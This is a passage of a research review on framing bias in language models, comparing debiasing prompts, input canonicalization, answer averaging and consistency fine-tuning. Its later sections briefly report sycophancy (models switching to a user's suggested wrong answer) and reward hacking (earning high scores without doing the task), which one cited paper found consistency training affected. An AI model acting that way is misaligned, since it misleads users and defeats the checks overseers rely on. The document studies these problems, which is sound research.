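- **Stereotypes.** The model had to assign words to Sara or John. It gave "home" and "family" to Sara and "business" and "career" to John. After the follow-up, it said that it had followed gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list.
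- **Missing knowledge.** The model answered a multiple-choice question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had invented, although "I don't know" was an option. After the follow-up, it said that the disorder appeared to be fictional.
- **Missing evidence.** The model described the "too much choice" effect, in which more options make people less likely to choose, without mentioning doubts about it. After the follow-up, it mentioned failed replications and critical reviews.

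Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results, and found comparable behavior in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. These demonstrations show that a model can produce relevant criticism missing from its first answer. They are not controlled tests, and none of them uses a frame pair. Hills also did not ask the question after correct answers. In all three published examples, the model began with some form of "yes". If it also does this after correct answers, the "yes" is not evidence of an error.

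The model also recognized problems without fully correcting them. In the first example, it offered to write a new list but did not write one. In the third, it still called the effect "real and supported" under certain conditions, although the review of 50 experiments that Hills cites found an average effect of almost zero. The effect may exist in some settings, but the model's correction was mild.

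Framing would be a harder case because the follow-up question does not mention it. A model that has read only the loss wording must produce the gain wording without being asked to, then work out how its answer would have differed. The question can also influence the model, because the user may seem to be hinting that the answer is wrong.

### Checking the answer in stages

Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, put the self-examination into a single prompt with five steps:

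1. Clarify what the text means.
2. Make a preliminary judgment.
3. Critically assess that judgment, and reconsider it if unsure.
4. Confirm a final decision and explain it.
5. Rate confidence in the decision from 0% to 100%.

In one example, the model had to determine whether "What are the most beautiful beaches in the world?" and "What is the most beautiful beach?" are paraphrases. It first responded that one question is about several beaches and the other is about one. After reassessing, it answered that both are requests for essentially the same information.

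Wang and Zhao tested Llama 2, PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten sets of language-understanding tasks. When the prompt asked the models to question their own judgment, average scores were 4.8% to 6.4% higher, in relative terms, than with "Let's think step by step". They reported the best result from several runs, which may overstate the gain. On the paraphrase task, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.9%.

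They did not test framing. The paraphrase task is similar, since the model must recognize that two wordings mean the same thing, but it shows the model both wordings, while a user who asks for advice normally supplies only one. When the model reviews its first judgment of the user's question, it therefore has nothing to compare that judgment with. The first judgment also stays in the text the model reads during the review, so a first impression shaped by a loss frame can influence the review.

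### Rewriting the question first

A model can also remove the bias from the question before answering it. Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024) called this method self-help in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*. Their framing test described a college applicant and asked either "Would you admit this student?" or "Would you reject this student?" The share of students admitted should be the same either way. They report that self-help reduced biased answer patterns, but this result combines several biases and comes from models that are now old.

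Self-help has an advantage over the other prompts because the model corrects the question instead of its answer. If it rewrites both versions as "Should the college admit or reject this student?", it doesn't have to estimate how much the original wording would have changed its decision. It still has to recognize the frame and preserve the facts when it rewrites the question.

This is harder with probabilities. A model might rewrite "a 40% chance that it will not work" as "a 40% chance of failure", which sounds neutral but is still a loss frame. It might also delete useful information, such as a warning from the user's accountant. Stating the probabilities of both success and failure gives the model a definite target, and it brought disagreement close to the repeat baseline in FrameBench-HPS.

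*Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) criticizes self-help for rewriting prompts without first diagnosing the bias. In its alternative, the model decides whether the prompt contains a bias, identifies the kind, rewrites the prompt accordingly, and repeats the process. The paper reports higher average accuracy than earlier methods, especially when a prompt contains several biases. The diagnosis gives the model a better chance of recognizing a frame, but each round adds steps.

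### A controlled test of debiasing instructions

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B with and without debiasing instructions. For judgment questions, the instruction was to think carefully and "base your decision only on the objective facts and expected outcomes". The paper divided the biases into four families.

| Family | What the questions tested | Change with the instruction |
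|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 30 biases, including anchoring, sunk costs and framing | Accuracy down 4.4 points |
| Information processing | Mainly whether the order of two answers affects the choice | Accuracy down 1.1 points |
| Social | Stereotypes in ambiguous situations | Accuracy up 5.9 points |
| Response | Preference for the first option in a survey question | Position independence up 40.5 points |

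Only the judgment results directly concern framing. Huang and colleagues define framing as an information-processing bias, but their information-processing questions do not test it. The framing questions are in the judgment set, where an answer counts as accurate if it matches the model's answer without the bias trigger. Accuracy on the framing questions rose from 17.7% to 24.3%, although it fell across the judgment set as a whole.

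This is weak evidence that the instruction helps. Accuracy was still below 25%, and the gain is only about twice the standard error if we treat the 100 framing pairs on each of three models as independent. With 30 biases in the family, a gain of this size could easily appear for one of them by chance. The instruction also did considerable harm elsewhere, for example reducing accuracy from 42.8% to 21.8% on questions about hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards.

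The large gain in position independence concerns option order rather than framing, and the instruction may not have caused it. Huang and colleagues added a note that the options were in random order, but they also shuffled them. If a model always answers that living standards will "get better", and the original question lists that option first, the model will pick the first option less often after the shuffle even though its answer is the same.

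Huang and colleagues recommend debiasing prompts for social and response biases. For the other two families of bias, they recommend activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs. Even for social bias, Lim and colleagues found that several debiasing prompts reduced average bias but left a substantial difference between positively and negatively worded questions.

### More detailed prompts and better models

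Instructions to be objective often come with other changes, such as more context or a list of steps. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of detail across 45 models and more than 2.8 million responses. Its resistance score is the share of responses that do not show the bias.

| Prompt level | What it adds | Framing resistance | Average for eight biases |
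|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little beyond the basic question | 0.473 | 0.610 |
| 2 | Context and a clear request | 0.509 | 0.632 |
| 3 | A list of subtasks | 0.561 | 0.644 |
| 4 | A description of a good answer | 0.538 | 0.655 |
| 5 | Further true information | 0.549 | 0.655 |

The best level improved framing resistance by about 9 points. Levels 3 and 4 often included words such as "objective" and "fair", but they changed other things too, so the gain can't be attributed to asking for objectivity alone. More detail can also reduce resistance to a bias. For overattribution, the tendency to blame behavior on character instead of circumstances, resistance fell from 0.667 at level 1 to 0.523 at level 3.

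The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt. Framing resistance ranged from 0.132 for Qwen2.5 1.5B to 0.941 for o4-mini, a reasoning model. Size helped, but not consistently. Qwen2.5's score rose from 0.358 with 7 billion parameters to 0.602 with 32 billion, then fell to 0.558 with 72 billion. Training to reason made a larger difference. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0.826, compared with 0.365 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of that size.

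However, Knipper and colleagues did not test equivalent frames. In their example, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, because 89% of their patients survive. A model can work this out by subtraction, the kind of task where reasoning helps most. The results are weaker evidence of whether a model would give the same advice about one surgeon described both ways.

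### Lost answers, hedging and length

Any prompt that makes a model reconsider can lead it to abandon a correct answer. If a is the share of first answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and l the share of correct answers that it loses, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − al

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a follow-up prompt then asks it to question its answers. If the model corrects half of its 20 wrong answers but changes 15% of its correct ones to wrong ones, it gains 10 and loses 12, so accuracy falls to 78%. At 80% accuracy, the prompt helps only if the share of wrong answers corrected is more than four times the share of correct answers lost. At 95% accuracy, it must be more than 19 times. The same prompt can therefore improve a weak model's accuracy and reduce a strong one's.

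Self-revision does not always cause such losses. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) guided models through revisions based on methods that reduce prejudice in people, and tracked accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. The two best approaches were revision alone and revision with fine-tuning, and the best result was 2% average bias with 90% reasoning accuracy. They studied social bias, where the model can learn what a stereotype looks like, so the result may not carry over to framing.

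Hedging is harder to detect because it can look like an improvement. In FrameBench-HPS, a warning that made a model answer "uncertain" every time would eliminate the flips but make the advice useless. Knipper and colleagues' resistance score has a similar weakness because it counts a response unrelated to either option as resistant. A fair test would report how often the model gives a definite answer, alongside the flip rate and the repeat baseline under the same prompt.

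These prompts require different amounts of computation. A one-sentence warning adds almost none, while the five-step prompt makes the model write a judgment, a critique and a confidence rating. Asking "Could you be wrong?" requires a second reply, and the model must also process the first exchange to write it. *BiasFreeBench* (2025), a benchmark for reducing social bias, points out that self-help needs two runs of the model; repeated diagnosis and rewriting needs more runs.

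## Restating the input so that both wordings are visible

A debiasing prompt leaves the framed sentence in place, so the model still has to estimate how much that sentence has shifted its judgment. Developers can avoid this by changing what the model reads. They can replace the user's wording with a standard form, have the model revise its answer after reading the opposite wording, or ask the question in every wording and average the answers.

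### A standard form for probabilities

Canonicalization means rewriting an input into one standard form. When a choice has two possible outcomes, it takes three steps:

1. Find the stated probability and the outcome it refers to.
2. Subtract the probability from 100% to get the probability of the other outcome.
3. Replace the original statement with one that gives both probabilities in a fixed order.

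One user might write that a treatment has a 60% chance of working, and another that it has a 40% chance of not working. After canonicalization, both prompts give a 60% probability of success and a 40% probability of failure. If the prompts are otherwise the same, the model reads identical text, and any remaining difference between its answers is noise.

Zhang and colleagues compared canonicalization with frame-robust prompting, which keeps the user's sentence and adds an instruction. The instruction was to identify both probabilities before giving advice and to rely on them, "not on whether the outcome is phrased in positive or negative terms". They used the same three models as for the repeat baseline (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and the same 32 scenarios, which they had not used to develop the prompts. The last column of the table shows how much riskier the models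 rated the action under loss wording, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Changed directly between yes and no | Extra risk under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational, no remedy | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.36 |
| With the frame-robust instruction | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.15 |
| Canonicalized | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.01 |

The repeat baseline was 7.1%, so canonicalization removed essentially the whole framing effect. The instruction removed about 11 percentage points, or two-fifths of the disagreement not due to noise.

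Canonicalization could hardly have failed in this test, because it makes the two prompts identical. The 6.7% is in effect a second measurement of the repeat baseline. The result confirms that a correct rewrite solves the problem, but not that software can produce one from ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues had written the scenarios themselves and knew the probability in each. A real user might write "my doctor says it fails two times out of five", and a program would have to recognize this as a 60% chance of success.

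Suppose the rewriting step missed the probability in one pair of prompts out of ten, and those pairs still disagreed at the usual rate of 34.2%. The overall disagreement rate would be 0.9 × 6.7% + 0.1 × 34.2%, or about 9%, which is still a large improvement. Misreading a probability would be worse. If the program mistook 40% for the chance of success, the model would give consistent advice based on the wrong odds.

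The standard form can also be slanted. Zhang and colleagues put the positive outcome first, which might make every answer a little more optimistic. The flip rate can't detect this, because two users who word the question differently would still get the same advice. Comparing answers to this form with answers to one that puts the negative outcome first would detect it.

### Why the instruction did less

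An instruction to restate the odds both ways leaves the user's wording in the prompt. Models can easily convert a success rate into a failure rate, but mentioning failure can still make them more cautious about the same odds. Canonicalization, which converts every input to one standard wording, doesn't improve the model's judgment about risk, but it ensures that the same words influence that judgment every time.

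The answer format probably also made the instruction less effective. As in Elkins and Chun's audit, the decision came before the explanation, so a model without a separate reasoning stage had to give its advice before writing the two probabilities. A fairer test would put fields for both probabilities before the recommendation. This might narrow the gap between the two remedies, although the original wording would still be in the prompt.

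### Adding the other wording without removing the first

If a model only needs to see both wordings, a developer could keep the user's sentence and add the other wording. Chandramouli and Gernand ran a relevant experiment in November 2026, although they designed it to study the effect of additional information. For each choice between a safe option and a gamble, they wrote seven cards, covering cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. The benefits card describes what each option would save, and the worst-case card describes what it would lose, so a model that opens both cards reads both wordings.

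Each model first saw the scenario and the names of the cards, and chose up to two, three or four to open. It then read those cards and picked an option. In another condition it answered without any cards. The six models made 11,519 choices in total. Every scenario appeared in both gain and loss wording, and the table shows how many percentage points less often each model chose the safe option under loss wording.

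| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Chandramouli and Gernand name two other things that may have caused part of the drop from no cards to two. The format of the prompt changed, since only models with cards went through a round of choosing them before answering. The cards also favored the safe option. In the outbreak scenario, for example, the gamble would, according to the cards, take effect about two weeks late and might have unknown side effects.

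This second problem matters because the models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording. Reasons to play safe could therefore raise the rate mainly under loss wording, closing the gap even if the model is as sensitive to framing as before. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 38% of loss-worded runs without cards and in 96% with four. The cards may have made it less sensitive to the wording, or their case against the gamble may have shifted its choices without changing that sensitivity. Cards balanced between the options could separate these explanations.

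The comparison between two and four cards is cleaner because the format stayed the same. The gap shrank by 7 to 13 points for four models but grew by 8 points for Qwen3 and by 30 for GPT-4o-mini. With a limit of four, GPT-4o-mini opened the worst-case card in 95% of runs and the benefits card in 86%, so it opened both in at least 81%. Its gap was still 66 points, larger than without any cards, and the cards' bias toward the safe option cannot explain that.

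Some models therefore still show a framing gap after seeing both wordings. The scenario still described the safe option as a loss or a gain, and GPT-4o-mini apparently kept responding to that description. Most of GPT-4.1's remaining gap came from one scenario, the outbreak worded as 400 certain deaths, which closely resembles the disease problem. Without the outbreak, its gap was 0 to 1 point whenever it had cards.

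### Writing the opposite question and revising the answer

In the card experiment, the researchers supplied the second wording. DeFrame, the method that Lim and colleagues proposed in February 2026, has the model write it. They designed it for social bias, and it has three stages:

1. **Framing integration.** The model answers the question, then rewrites it with the key phrase replaced by its opposite.
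2. **Guideline generation.** The model reads both versions and writes a paragraph on how to answer them consistently and without stereotypes.
3. **Self-revision.** The model checks its first answer against the guideline and changes it if necessary.

One question from the BBQ bias benchmark describes a man and a woman who are the last people left at a party, and asks the model who was acting calmly and reasonably. The opposite question asks who was acting irrationally. The text doesn't show who did either, so the right answer to both questions is that there is not enough information. A model that names the man in one case and the woman in the other is relying on a stereotype.

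Lim and colleagues tested DeFrame on the eight open models in which they had measured framing disparity. On BBQ, it reduced the disparity by 92% on average and the bias score by 93%. For four of the models, they also added DeFrame's stages one at a time. The next table averages the size of the framing disparity over their results for disability, gender and race. The bias score runs from −100 to 100.

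| Procedure | Calls to the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | 7.4 | 12.6 | 8.4 | 15.8 |
| Answer and revise | 2 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Add a guideline | 3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Add the opposite question | 4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Averaged over the four models, the disparity falls from 11.0 to 3.3 with the second call, to 1.8 with the third and to 0.9 with the fourth. The second call has the model check its answer for bias before it has seen any opposite wording, and the third asks the opposite question. A developer who used only the first two calls would get about three-quarters of the improvement, though much less with Gemma, which needed the guideline.

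### When the text does contain the answer

These results come only from BBQ questions whose correct answer is "unknown". DeFrame's guideline prompt also gives "unknown" as the safe reply when evidence is insufficient, so it steers the model toward the correct answer. A model that always answered "unknown" would have a bias score of zero under both wordings, and therefore a framing disparity of zero.

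BBQ also has questions that would expose such a model because their text supplies the answer, for example by adding that the woman lost her temper while the man stayed calm. Lim and colleagues left these questions out, but Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) used them in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* to test similar prompts. One was Self-Debiasing, in which the model looks for bias in its first output and then answers again. With Llama 3.1 8B, it raised accuracy from 54.5% to 87.7% on questions without enough information, but lowered it from 91.2% to 73.0% where the text supplied the answer. A simpler debiasing instruction placed before the question changed both accuracies less, to 75.1% and 86.1%.

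Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in older models and recorded the wrong answers. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step about avoiding bias, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89.1% to 71.5%, while its rate of "unknown" answers to them rose from 7.1% to 26.8%, which accounts for the whole loss. The harm is common but not inevitable, since one of the three prompts improved Llama 2's accuracy on answerable questions.

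DeFrame might do better, because its guideline recommends "unknown" only when evidence is lacking. It might also do worse, because once the text is informative, the opposite question has a different answer: the man was calm and the woman was irrational. "Unknown" is the only reply that can be right for both questions, so a model instructed to answer them consistently may default to it even when the text gives the answer. Running DeFrame on the rest of BBQ would show whether it does better or worse.

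Lim and colleagues tested it on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve an insurance claim, where "unknown" is not an option. Their score compares how readily a model makes favorable decisions about different groups. For women compared with men, the framing disparity shrank for five models and grew for three. Its average size fell from 0.17 to 0.07, but almost all of that drop came from Qwen2.5 7B, and the average for the other seven models fell only from 0.08 to 0.07. The large reductions on BBQ therefore may not carry over to the kind of decision people want advice on.

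### Asking in every wording and averaging

A program can also avoid relying on the model to reconcile the two wordings. It generates every wording in a fixed set, puts each to the model in a separate conversation, and averages the results. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, gives the general formula for K prompts, where P(a | k) is the probability of answer a under prompt k:

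average P(a) = (1/K) Σ P(a | k)

Suppose a model recommends a treatment with 80% probability under gain wording and 40% under loss wording. The program adds whichever version the user didn't write and averages the two probabilities, so the result is (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60% for either wording. The framing effect disappears from the average, however large it was, because both versions lead to the same set of prompts.

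This requires using the same wordings with the same weights each time. If the program kept the user's sentence, added two paraphrases of it, and included only one opposite version, the first user would get (3 × 80% + 40%) / 4 = 70%, and the second would get (80% + 3 × 40%) / 4 = 50%. The gap would shrink by half, from 40 points to 20. A program that paraphrased the user's sentence without reversing the frame would leave the gap at about 40 points.

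The guarantee also applies to the probabilities, but many services return only a written answer, so the program has to estimate the probabilities by asking repeatedly. With ten answers under each wording, or twenty calls, the majority would still be "no" about one time in ten, and a tie would be slightly more common. Two users could therefore receive different advice by chance. If the service reveals the probabilities, two calls are enough.

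Nor does averaging make the answer right. If the model would recommend the treatment with probability s under neutral wording, and gain wording adds g while loss wording subtracts l, then

average = s + (g − l) / 2

The average matches the neutral answer only if the two frames shift the answer by equal amounts in opposite directions. Even then, the neutral answer may be wrong. For example, if it recommends a treatment despite medical evidence against it, both users get the same bad advice.

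The evidence for averaging comes mostly from changes in prompt format. *Mind Your Format* (2024) averaged predictions over five prompt templates, which improved accuracy for every model it covered and, in most setups, reduced the variation caused by template choice. Averaging over fewer templates was less reliable because one bad template could lower accuracy. The paper tested models that are now old on classification tasks, and its templates were not gain and loss frames. The arithmetic of averaging also applies to frames, but how good the averaged advice would be is an open question.

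Averaging also suits short answers better than written advice, since two explanations have no obvious average. For written advice, the 2021 survey describes averaging the probabilities of each next word as the model writes, which requires the developer to have access to those probabilities throughout the reply.

### Where restating fails

All these procedures need a correct opposite or standard wording, and some frames don't have one. A 40% chance of failure can be restated exactly as a 60% chance of success, but "harmful ideology" has no exact equivalent. Replacing it with "contested idea", as in one of the rewrites that Hwang and colleagues tested, changes the judgment as well as the tone. Probabilities can also be difficult to restate when there are more than two outcomes. If a treatment cures 60% of patients, some of the other 40% may stay the same and others may get worse. A sentence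 that calls all of them failures is accurate but leaves out how many got worse, which patients need to know.

Automatic rewriting can also change the facts. To build their test of yes-or-no decisions, Lim and colleagues had a language model reverse each final question, then checked the results by hand. In one published example, a mechanic applies for a security clearance, and the original question mentions good character references. The reversed version asks whether to deny the clearance, but it also changes the references from good to poor, so a different answer would be reasonable. DeFrame's rewriting step could make the same kind of mistake because it also has the model replace a phrase with its opposite.

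A second model can catch some of these errors. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested paraphrases with two judge models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, which didn't see each other's verdicts. Each checked whether the rewrite kept the task's meaning and constraints, read naturally, and really changed the wording. The researchers dropped a rewrite if either judge rejected it on any point, and found no changes of meaning when they read 50 of the paraphrases themselves. In a live system, this check would add two model calls per rewrite. A benchmark can drop a bad rewrite without harm, but a user whose rewrite failed would only get an answer to the original, framed question.

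A correct rewrite can still lose something the user meant to convey. Someone who writes about a 40% chance of losing their savings and never mentions the 60% chance of a profit may be more worried about the loss than interested in the gain. Canonicalization removes that emphasis. Zhang and colleagues recognize that different advice may be justified when a user's preferences are unclear, but this problem could not appear in their scenarios because the wording came from a template rather than a user.

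Keeping the user's sentence next to the standard form would preserve the emphasis, but it would also keep the frame, which was enough to influence GPT-4o-mini in the card experiment. A developer could instead have the model ask how serious the loss would be and add the reply to the standard form as a separate fact. This takes one more exchange, but the model no longer has to infer the user's preferences from the wording.

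## Fine-tuning on paired prompts

Rewriting prompts adds work to every request, and a failed rewrite leaves the framing in place. Fine-tuning changes the model so that it can read the original wording and still answer consistently. A developer needs pairs of differently framed prompts that should get the same answer, and a target answer for the model to learn. Choosing the target is harder than finding the pairs, because a developer can see that the model answered two prompts differently but can't tell from the pair which answer to keep.

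### The general objective

Ordinary training scores each answer separately. A model that recommends a treatment when its outcomes are described as gains, but advises against it when they are described as losses, can score well on both answers because each looks reasonable by itself. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring related answers together. A developer then has to decide which prompts to group, what to compare, and how heavily to penalize a difference.

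In their notation, R is true if two prompts should get matching answers, and S is true if the answers do match. The consistency score φ is −1 when R is true and S is false, and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes

L(θ) + λ × (average φ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L measures how well the model does on ordinary training examples, and λ sets the weight of consistency. Without L, the model could find a trivial solution. If it answered "uncertain" to every question, φ would always be 0, the best possible score.

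For a frame pair, the average φ is the negative of the probability that the two answers differ, so it penalizes randomness as well as framing. If a model recommends a treatment 60% of the time under both wordings, two independent answers will differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, and φ will average −0.48 even though the wording has no effect. To remove only the framing effect, a developer can compare each answer's probability under the two wordings, which is the same here. Other methods compare the model's internal activations.

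### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a simple way to train on pairs. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) uses the model's own answers as targets:

1. Give the model a clean prompt, which has no cue in it, and record the answer.
2. Add a cue to the prompt, such as "I think it is B."
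3. Attach the recorded answer to the altered prompt.
4. Mix these examples with general instructions and answers, so that the model keeps its other abilities.
5. Fine-tune the model on the mixture.

Chua and colleagues used BCT on cues, but the same steps would work for gain and loss wording. Suppose the clean prompt says that a treatment has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of not working, while the altered prompt mentions only the 40%. The model recommends the treatment in 70% of its answers to the clean prompt and 50% of its answers to the altered one. If the developer records many answers to the clean prompt, about 70% of the targets will be "yes". Let q be the probability that the model says yes to the altered prompt. Leaving aside the rest of the reply, the average training loss is

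loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 0.61 at q = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model toward recommending the treatment 70% of the time under loss wording too. The model would still sometimes contradict itself when asked twice, but the loss wording would no longer make it less likely to recommend the treatment.

The outcome depends on which prompt the developer treats as clean. The table assumes that training works perfectly and that the model recommended the treatment 80% of the time under gain wording before training.

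| Prompt treated as clean | Recommended, gain wording | Recommended, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 80% | 50% |
| Gain wording | 80% | 80% |
| Loss wording | 50% | 50% |
| Both probabilities stated | 70% | 70% |

Each choice removes the framing effect, but the resulting models give quite different advice. If the bias comes from a cue, the developer can get a clean prompt by deleting the added sentence. Chua and colleagues point out that some biases have no clean prompt, since answer options, for example, must appear in some order. Frames have a similar problem because a sentence about the odds has to mention success, failure or both. Stating both is the most neutral choice, although one still has to come first.

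### Where the target answers come from

A developer could also write the target answers or take them from an existing dataset. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe two ways stored answers become outdated. The developer may have changed the rules for how the model should respond, or the answers may come from a weaker model, so that training on them makes the new model perform worse. BCT avoids both problems by recording new answers from the model it is about to train.

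Irpan and colleagues compared BCT with fine-tuning on stored answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, using four Gemma models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. The stored answers gave worse results on every model, except that the two methods tied at resisting the user's suggestion on the smallest one. BCT did not reduce accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Matching internal activations worked about as well as BCT against sycophancy. The comparison shows that old answers from a weaker model are poor targets, but not that a model's own answers are better than new, correct ones.

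Training a model on its own answers also preserves its mistakes. If a model is too cautious about a treatment under every wording, BCT will teach it to remain so. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the same consistency methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, but increased sycophancy. When two models of different sizes labeled identical prompts, their labels diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This suggests that sycophancy is the more consistent fault, so training for consistency will preserve it.

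This seems to contradict the results for BCT, which reduces sycophancy. The results probably differ because the targets come from different sources. BCT takes its target from a prompt without the user's opinion, so the opinion can't influence it. When a method looks for agreement among several prompts that all contain the opinion, the opinion can influence the target.

Fine-tuning on fixed targets can correct a consistent mistake if someone knows the right answer. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) uses rational forecasts to fine-tune models that overreact to recent investment returns. It is harder to set a target for whether to accept a 60% chance of success. The person writing the target would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the model would learn that person's attitude to risk.

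### What training on cues achieved

Chua and colleagues tested BCT on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that is now outdated. They trained it on 10,000 examples in which the user suggested an answer, plus 10,000 general instructions. They chose the suggested answers at random so that some would be correct and the model would learn to ignore suggestions rather than reject them. A control model received the same amount of training on its own answers to clean prompts.

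They then measured how many percentage points more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and option order, they measured the share of answers that changed.

| Influence on the answer | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
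| An earlier example contains a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| The prompt argues for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The order of two options changes | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight untrained influences | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT nearly eliminated the effect of the trained cue, even on new kinds of questions. It also reduced the effect of the untrained influences by 37% on average, compared with 12% for the control, which had no training on cues. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion in training. When they used only one, the reduction on untrained influences fell to 20%.

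On questions without cues, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%. The control's fell to 61.1%, so the loss probably came from fine-tuning in general. The general instructions helped preserve the model's other abilities. Without them, its score on a test of following instructions fell from 8.41 to 8.25 out of 10. Developers can use many more general examples than cue examples, since BCT still reduced influences not covered in training by about a third when cue examples made up only 2% of the training data.

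### Why this does not carry over to framing

A model that has learned to ignore cues might also be less sensitive to other changes in wording. Chua and colleagues tested this on 600 questions by having GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each and checking that the correct answer stayed the same. They measured how much the model's answers varied with entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the ten paraphrases that received answer a. Entropy is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two answers.

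The model became slightly less consistent, with the average rising from 1.01 bits before training to 1.10 bits after BCT. The control also reached 1.10 bits, so the cues didn't cause the increase. GPT-4 scored 0.76 bits, which shows that GPT-3.5 had room to improve.

The likely reason is that a cue, unlike a paraphrase or a frame, appears in its own sentence, which a model can learn to ignore. Chua and colleagues suggest the same explanation for why BCT did no better than the control on option order.

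Success against cues is therefore weak evidence that a method will reduce framing sensitivity. Chua and colleagues trained only on cues, and the training failed to transfer to paraphrases. BCT might still work on frames if developers trained a model on frame pairs.

### Letting the wordings vote

Training directly on different wordings has worked better. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that needs neither correct answers nor a clean prompt. The model answers a question under 4 to 15 prompt templates, and the answer it gives under more than half of them becomes the training target for all of them. If no answer has a majority, training skips the question. The method also moves the model's output probabilities under the less confident templates toward those under the most confident templates that produced the majority answer.

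Hejabi and colleagues trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 11 classification datasets. Agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen templates produce the same answer. F1 measures how well the answers match the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Agreement before → after | F1 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.9% → 78.5% | 47.5 → 56.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% → 74.3% | 43.2 → 51.1 |

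Consistency and accuracy improved together because the majority answer was usually better than a typical single answer. Training Qwen on majority answers alone raised agreement as much as the full method did, and it raised F1 by 8.4 points, compared with 8.9 for the full method. Agreement also rose in 64 of 80 combinations when Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on one dataset and tested it on another.

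Because the method uses the model's own answers as targets, it fails when the majority of them are wrong. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Qwen's agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0%, but its F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

With only a gain wording and a loss wording, an answer would also need both votes for a majority, so training would skip every pair on which the model changed its answer, the pairs that show a framing effect. A third, neutral wording could break the tie, but it would decide the target whenever the other two disagreed. Adding several paraphrases of the gain wording would tilt the vote toward gain-framed answers. The developer no longer has to name a clean prompt, but choosing the wordings influences the target in much the same way.

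### Whether a consistency penalty adds anything

If correct answers are available, a developer can train the model to give them under many different wordings. Two comparisons suggest that adding an explicit penalty for inconsistency to this training brings little further benefit.

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks, changing only the formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and the style of option labels. They compared LoRA fine-tuning on examples in varied formats with a baseline of few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt. LoRA saves computation by training only a small set of added parameters.

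LoRA raised accuracy well above the baseline, but it significantly reduced the spread (the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats) on only one of the eight models. Six showed no clear difference, and the spread grew on the other. Adding a penalty for different output probabilities produced lower accuracy and a larger spread than LoRA with varied formats alone. The gain in accuracy also depended on the training data, since LoRA models trained on a different dataset did worse than the few-shot baseline.

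Some methods that leave the model unchanged did better on consistency. Batch calibration estimates how strongly a model favors each answer across many questions, then subtracts that preference. It raised accuracy on all eight models and reduced the spread on six, but did poorly when one answer was correct much more often than the others. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, Seleznyov and colleagues took a majority vote over several formats. The table gives results on ten of the tasks, with two small models for comparison.

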